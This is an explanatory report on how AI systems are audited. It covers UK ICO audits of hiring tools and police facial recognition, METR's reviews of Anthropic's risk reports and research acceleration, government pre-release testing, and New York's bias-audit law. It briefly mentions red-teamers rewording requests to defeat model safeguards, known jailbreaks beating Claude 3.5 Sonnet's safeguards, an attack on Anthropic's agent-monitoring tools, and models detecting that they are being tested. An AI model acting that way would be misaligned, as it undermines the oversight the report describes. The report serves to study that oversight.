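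An employer might not realise it is making decisions this way. Suppose the ranking tool puts 400 applicants in order and a recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs. The recruiter has decided on those 20 people, but the software may have rejected the other 380 on its own. The ICO says an employer that involves people in its decisions must do so consistently for every candidate at the same stage of hiring.

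This finding is useful because it concerns tools in use, but it can't show how common the problem is. The ICO said only "many" and "likely", and the employers had chosen to take part. Those with poor practices had a reason not to, so the problem could be more common among employers in general.

### Police facial recognition

The ICO's police audits cover two uses of facial recognition. Live systems check the faces of people passing a camera against a watchlist. Retrospective systems check a stored image, such as a still from a security camera, against a database of photographs.

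The ICO (2025) announced the first of these audits, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, in August 2025. The audits examine how forces govern the technology and do not assess the technology itself in detail. By March 2026 the ICO had also audited Essex Police and Leicestershire Police (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). Its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) adds West Yorkshire Police, whose audit was under way, and Greater Manchester Police, with an audit in April.

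That makes six forces, but the overall results, published on 18 August 2026, refer to five. The ICO most likely counted South Wales and Gwent as one, because it audited them together and published a single executive summary for both. Alternatively, the total may omit one of the later audits.

The Metropolitan Police is not among the six, although it used live facial recognition before most other forces. It instead faced a judicial review of whether its use of the technology was lawful. Computer Weekly reported that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that enforces equality law, received permission in August 2025 to intervene in the case.

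#### Results from the forces

The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO found that forces met its standards in some areas but that compliance was "inconsistent overall". They needed to improve in several ways:

- Senior officers should have clear responsibility for the technology, and the staff who use it need better training and a clear understanding of their roles.
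- Forces should record what personal information they use, where it comes from and who receives it.
- They should take images for retrospective searches only from appropriate sources, and delete them when they are no longer needed.
- They should check that systems are accurate and reduce the risk of bias.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that compliance was better for live than for retrospective facial recognition. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, said that "significant improvements are still needed".

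Essex Police, whose system went through several separate tests, took the most drastic step of any of these forces. It paused its live deployments before the ICO's auditors arrived because it had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO then worked with the force on those problems. It also recommended that every force routinely test for bias, whether the bias comes from the technology's design, its training data or the choice of people on the watchlist.

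An audit of governance can establish whether a force carries out such tests, but it does not itself measure error rates, and it depends on people telling the regulator what they know. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) records that, until shortly before December 2025, nobody had told the ICO about bias in the algorithm used to search the Police National Database.

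#### How police inspectors approached the same technology

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its own report on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. The inspectorate can recommend changes but, unlike the ICO, cannot order them. Its inspectors looked at what investigators did after the software suggested a match.

Some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, which they must back up with further enquiries before taking enforcement action. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*, adds that some investigators made too few of these enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with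 several faces, which made the results less reliable.

The ICO had recommended better training three months earlier. The inspectors' findings help explain why training matters, since an officer who misunderstands a match could arrest the wrong person. The two bodies also agreed on some faults, including the risk of bias and the retention of images that forces should have deleted. The inspectors wrote of "some" and a "small number" without making the scale of the problem clear, much as the ICO wrote of "many" employers.

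### Do organisations carry out what they accept?

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of success because a company accepts a recommendation when it writes its action plan, before it has done or paid for the work. The rates are also so uniformly high that they are little help in judging any particular programme.

| ICO audits | Recommendations | Accepted in full or in part | What the ICO reported about progress |
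|---|---|---|---|
| Police and criminal justice, general data protection, 2020–23 | 1,075 | 97% | 55% of accepted urgent recommendations unfinished at follow-up |
| All sectors, 2022–23 | Over 1,500 | Over 99% | 96% of accepted recommendations finished or in progress at follow-up |
| AI recruitment tools, 2023–24 | 296 | 100% | Some companies had "undertaken work towards" the changes |
| Police facial recognition, 2025–26 | 107 | 100% | Forces "willing to engage and make changes" |

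The best evidence on whether organisations carry out recommendations comes from the ICO's general police audits, which examined matters such as record-keeping and staff training but not AI. The 16 organisations rejected only 3% of the recommendations, but when the ICO returned, more than half of the urgent recommendations they had accepted were still in progress. The ICO called the delay a "significant risk".

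The sample is small. The 16 audits produced 89 urgent recommendations, and the ICO had followed up with no more than nine of the organisations. Unfinished work also does not necessarily mean neglect. Many organisations were struggling to complete a record of all the personal data they held, which involves tracing information through every department. Organisations in the wider 2022–23 programme told the ICO that they could not afford some changes and that others were impossible with their current technology.

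The 96% figure for all sectors counts both completed recommendations and those that organisations were still working on. All the unfinished urgent recommendations from the police audits would count as successes by that measure, because the ICO described them as in progress. The two results may therefore reflect similar behaviour, even though the 96% figure looks far better.

Consensual audits sometimes lead to changes in a product. After auditing games companies, the ICO saw evidence of changes to protect children, such as switching off chat and friends lists by default for under-18s. Someone can check these changes in the product. The recruitment and facial recognition results include no comparable account of a fault that the ICO found, the organisation repaired and the ICO then retested.

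The ICO may know more about repairs than it publishes. On 17 December 2025 it published an entry on its website about a follow-up audit of Merseyside Police. *Merseyside Police* (2025) states in one sentence that the ICO followed up its data protection audit of the force with the force's consent, but gives no results.

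## What do developers' own reviews and voluntary outside checks cover?

Developers decide what to examine in their own reviews and what to open up to voluntary outside checks. The reviews that large AI companies publish mostly concern severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. An employer whose CV-ranking tool runs on one of those models would learn little from these reviews about whether the tool treats applicants fairly. Other voluntary checks cover particular applications, and Singapore has run a pilot of such checks.

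| Review | Who sets the scope | What the reviewer can see | Who can edit or withhold the result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The developer | Whatever management allows | The developer | Before release or in use |
| System card | The developer | Whatever management allows | The developer | Release of a new model |
| Risk report | The developer | Whatever management allows | The developer | Models in use, including inside the company |
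| Assessor under an agreement | The developer and the assessor | Whatever the agreement allows | Depends on the agreement | Before release or in use |
| Government institute | The institute, within the access it gets | Usually the model, sometimes its safeguards | The institute, which leaves out confidential material | Mostly before release |

### Internal audits, system cards and risk reports

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its system. The maker of the CV-ranking tool would choose which groups of applicants to compare, how large a gap in scores to tolerate and who may read the results. Its staff can see the code, the training data and customers' complaints, which outsiders rarely see. But if they find a serious fault, management can choose not to disclose it.

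Developers of the most advanced models usually assess them in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build such models. Internal teams first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability set by the company, such as giving substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

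Developers publish some of their reviews. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests and their results. A risk report covers several models over a period of months and gives the developer's argument for how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. It can include models that the developer uses internally and has never released.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its second risk report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report covers February to July and four kinds of threat. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that a model might act against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings (misalignment) from "very low" to "low". It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

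Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that nobody at the company had noticed for 11 months. It retroactively changed one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk to a worse one. Outsiders would have struggled to reconstruct this history without the company's records.

### What outside assessors are for

The Frontier Model Forum lists three reasons to bring in an outside assessor: to confirm the developer's work, to test the model with different methods, and to add expertise or staff the developer lacks.

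An assessor can check the developer's work by repeating the most important tests, especially those with results that were surprising or close to a threshold. This requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. An assessor can also examine whether a test measures what the developer claims. A quiz about pathogens, for example, may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A third option is to review the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release the model, looking for unstated assumptions or omitted evidence. The Forum warns that such a review relies on documents, which describe how safeguards should work and may not match how they actually work.

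Assessors who use their own methods may find risks that the developer never thought to test for. Some try to defeat the safeguards, as an attacker would, by rewording a forbidden request or persisting after the model refuses over a long conversation. The results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and even an expert team can miss an attack that users discover after release.

An assessor that only contributes expertise does not check the developer's claims. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company then runs itself. Readers who see the specialist's name in a system card could easily and wrongly assume that the specialist gave an independent opinion on the model.

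The Forum's account reflects its members' interests. It says outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it, lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. It also notes that few organisations can do this work and that they have no shared technical standards, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

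### METR's reviews of AI companies

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It has also tested systems that the companies use internally. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the tools that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise that it and an employee of Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI.

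METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". No law requires its reviews, and a company can decline to take part.

METR's work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what confirming a developer's argument involves. Anthropic had concluded there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

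METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed with only Anthropic's report to go on. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have missed all of these problems.

Anthropic had also relied on unpublished internal evidence, some of which METR had seen in other projects. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

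For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, a statement it could not make about Anthropic in November.

### METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI models. The longer one was METR's own investigation. Such a speed-up would matter for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could make dangerous advances faster than anyone can assess them.

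#### Access and redactions

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

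The data covered models that Anthropic had not released and included the dates when they became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that someone who watches only public launches would not know that such a model was already helping with research. Because employees use these models before release, the usual division between checks before release and checks of systems in use does not hold for them.

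Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and on what employees said.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

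Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. Brinsa also quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

While METR was still at work, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no equity in the company they assess.

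A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

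These terms allow less redaction than the ones METR described in November, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. It is unclear how the two arrangements fit together. Even the narrower terms let the company redact details of model design, which could explain why its research is accelerating.

#### The estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

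The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

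The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration was put at about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, then rose to 1.9 when newer internal models were added. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

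METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

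In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because employees voted with emoji reactions. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this estimate does not necessarily conflict with an overall acceleration of about two times. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

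The reasoning is that a model's ability depends on both computing power and better methods. If growth in computing power stays the same, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these equal weight, the necessary increase in labour is the square of the increase in the rate at which methods improve:

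$$(2\text{ to }3)^2 = 4\text{ to }9$$

Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra puts the current figure at about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. This estimate makes the poll result plausible, but it is based on assumptions about how research works and can't replace the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

Readers can therefore check that some acceleration is likely, but they have to trust METR on its size and cause. They have some reason to, since METR had access to far more data than any other outsider and reported disagreement within its own team. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well it applies to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

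### METR's review of the August risk report

In its second document of 5 November, METR checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this at the time, along with Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products.

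METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

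Although 1.97 is less than two, the public wording understated how close Anthropic was to a limit that it had set for itself. Its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research.
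- The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

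Only a reviewer with the private version could have made this comparison. It came 12 weeks after the report was published in August, and would have been more useful at the time of publication. The review did not legally require Anthropic to correct its report or change its safeguards.

Anthropic did change its public position soon afterwards. Before METR published its review, the company had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced the change, but the earlier filing shows that the company was already moving towards this position.

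### Voluntary testing by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models with the developers' agreement. Both are government bodies, but neither acts as a regulator in this testing. They design their own tests, and the developers decide what access to give. In August 2024 the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release.

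The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before Anthropic released it in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and whether its safeguards worked. The American team reported that publicly known techniques defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published their findings in November, about four weeks after the release.

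Government testers have also examined a system in use. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a stronger result than an accepted recommendation because it links a specific fault to a repair, although the account comes from the company.

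The British institute has said that its tests are not comprehensive and do not certify that any model is safe. It publishes only some of its results and leaves out commercially confidential or security-sensitive details. Testing before release is also limited because the institutes may have little time and some models can detect that they are being tested. Such testing also cannot show how a particular employer or hospital will use the model.

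### Checks of applications in Singapore and Europe

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot examined how organisations use AI. The AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up to promote AI testing, launched the pilot in February 2025 with the country's media and technology regulator. They paired 17 deployers of generative AI, including hospitals and banks, with 16 specialist testing firms. The deployers took part voluntarily, and which risks the firms tested for depended on each application's purpose.

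The main results, published in May 2025, were lessons about how to test an application:

- General tests of a model are a poor guide to the risks of an application, so testers have to start from what it is for. A model's score on a general knowledge test, for example, does not show whether it summarises medical records correctly.
- Deployers rarely have suitable test data ready. Testers often have to create it, including unusual cases that could cause harm.
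- Checking only the final answer can hide the source of an error. An application may retrieve the wrong document and then summarise it perfectly.
- Another AI model can grade large numbers of answers, but people need to check that it grades them as an expert would.

The pilot shows that outside testing of real applications is practical, but its results can't establish how safe such applications generally are, because the participants volunteered and the tests differed between applications.

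A developer can also examine an application without an outside tester. A self-assessment from January 2026 used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to examine a system that recognises emotions in people's faces. The catalogue covers fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. In each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets targets, documents the measures taken to meet them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This produces a reasoned case that others can inspect, but the assessor chooses many of the targets.

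The exercise resembles internal control under the EU's AI Act, since the same party builds the case and judges it, but it was not a legal conformity assessment. Fraunhofer first published its catalogue in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of compliance. The Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind also do not begin until December 2027.

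A self-assessment might not be enough even then. Emotion recognition is in the same group of biometric uses as the stadium cameras, so the same rules on notified bodies will apply. The Act also already bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. No assessment could make it lawful for an employer to use such a system to judge how enthusiastic its staff are.

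### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, among other commitments, but the accord set no dates. In December the companies agreed deadlines with the government's AI task force, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

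| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce its plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

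The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and receive the results in 2028.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies have another month after hiring their auditors to set minimum standards for their safety controls. An auditor who starts work in early January may have to use other criteria, such as the company's existing safety policy, or wait for the company to write the standards it will be judged against.

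Anthropic may need to appoint someone other than METR, possibly with less access, to keep its promise to "hire" someone. METR already has an office and laptops at Anthropic, but it took no payment for its November assessment and has said that it never meant to present itself as an auditor.

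## What have audits required by law found in systems already in use?

New York City requires outside audits of hiring tools that employers already use, and the European Union requires them of very large online platforms. Companies can't decline these audits, though they can decline a consensual audit by the ICO or a review by METR. Audits under the two laws are the closest thing to a track record for formal AI auditing, because the EU's conformity assessments of high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. In New York, researchers have collected the published audits and state officials have rechecked some of them. The audits show some racial disparities, but few employers have published one, and many lack the data to show how a tool treats applicants.

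### Who needs a bias audit in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs associated with such an office.

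The employer is responsible for the audit, even if it rents the tool from another company. The maker of the CV-ranking tool may commission an audit and share it with customers, but each employer must make sure the tool was audited within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

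A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, which means that the employer does one of three things:

- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

An employer that shortlists strictly by a tool's ranking therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but gives its ranking the same weight as a written test and a reference may not. The law also doesn't cover software that searches for people who haven't applied, so it probably wouldn't cover the databases of copied profiles that the ICO found in its recruitment audits.

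The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's maker, or have a financial interest in either company. Nor can the auditor have helped to develop or use the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor largely decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

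### The impact ratio

Every audit must report the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the group with the highest rate}}$$

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool shortlists 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is:

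$$\frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.67$$

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

A ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Many of the companies in the ICO's recruitment audits also used this rule. Because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied with the law and can keep using the tool. But other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a claim.

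For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The result can differ greatly from what happens in hiring. If 100 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But the 20 highest scores could all belong to men, so a recruiter who reads only the top 20 CVs would see no women's CVs.

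### Few employers have published an audit

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators acting as job seekers looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have used it in a way the definition excludes. Others may have sent their notices by email or still have been looking for an auditor. Some may have commissioned an audit and not published the results, which would be a violation. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to publish its reasons. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

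Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit could help a plaintiff bring one. An employer with a poor result may therefore prefer to risk the penalty. This could explain why nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8.

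### What the published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of these audits in *Auditing the Audits*. Over about 18 months, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no central archive and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

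In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group at less than 0.8 times the rate of a white group. In the other 59%, there was no clear pattern to which groups did worse.

The two studies counted different things, so this result is not necessarily much worse than the students' results. The students' 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. That is about 30 ratios per report, so many reports could contain a low ratio even if low ratios were rare. With so many comparisons, an isolated low ratio may also be due to chance, especially for a small group.

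#### Missing information about applicants

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. This information was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits left out far more applicants than they included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. If $x$ applicants have no recorded group, they might all belong to the group in question, and the tool might have selected all or none of them. The group's true selection rate then lies within these limits:

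$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{applied} + x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{\text{selected} + x}{\text{applied} + x}$$

Suppose another 100 applicants in the earlier example didn't state their sex. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be from 40 out of 300 (13%) to 140 out of 300 (47%). Compared with the men's rate of 30%, this gives an impact ratio between 0.44 and 1.56. The published figure of 0.67 is therefore compatible with a strong bias against women or in their favour.

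By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, although most published ratios were above it. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves many audits without a clear answer.

Auditors can't fill in missing data on applicants' race by guessing from their names, because DCWP prohibits inferred data in bias audits. The ICO found in its recruitment audits that such guesses are too inaccurate for checking bias, which supports the rule. But under the rule, an employer that doesn't ask applicants about their race has to rely on data from elsewhere.

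#### Data from other employers, or from nobody

If there is too little real data, the auditor can use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one of them, the auditor generated the scores randomly, so the results provide no information about how the tool treats people.

Auditors can also pool records from several employers. This gives them more data but can hide differences between employers, which may set different cut-off scores for the same tool. Suppose one employer in a pool of ten sets a cut-off that excludes most Black applicants. The combined ratio might still look acceptable, and all ten employers could publish it. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Several companies had published what appeared to be the same results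 for tools made by HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software.

Under the law's definition, no impact ratio should exceed 1, because the calculation divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. As a result, the audits contain the least information about some of the smallest groups.

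Because of these faults, an audit can comply with the law without showing whether a tool discriminates. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed", even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

### How well the city checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

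DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had published the results. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation, and the Comptroller didn't establish that every potential violation broke the law. Still, the difference between the two results suggests that DCWP's review missed a lot.

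DLA Piper attributes part of the difference to procedure. The city's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could have found employers that used a tool without one, and those employers are the most likely to be breaking the law.

Complaints did little to fill this gap. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits under this law. Applicants may also not know that software rejected them, and so would have no reason to call.

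DCWP had described some of these problems itself. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources for the task. She added that DCWP had received few complaints and would continue to take an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

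Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have investigated without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that DCWP rarely conducted them. The review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller, at least as far as public documents show.

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. But a department that relies on complaints, and loses most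 of them, would not have such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

### What has changed since the Comptroller's audit

DCWP has since become a more aggressive regulator. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and that the city has given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The department's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. It is not yet clear whether the department will use its new resources to enforce Local Law 144.

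The duty to audit has not changed. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect city employees, including in hiring. It sets no deadline for the study and adds no duties for private employers.

Connecticut has adopted parts of New York's approach but not the audit. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that the state's new law will require employers to tell applicants about automated tools from October 2027. The notice must name the tool, its purpose, and the personal data it analyses. Employers don't have to test for bias, but a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider such tests. This would give employers a legal reason to test thoroughly, which New York's law doesn't provide because a superficial test satisfies it as well as a thorough one.

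### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Hartmann and colleagues contrast these audits, which examine services in operation, with the self-assessments that the AI Act requires before release.

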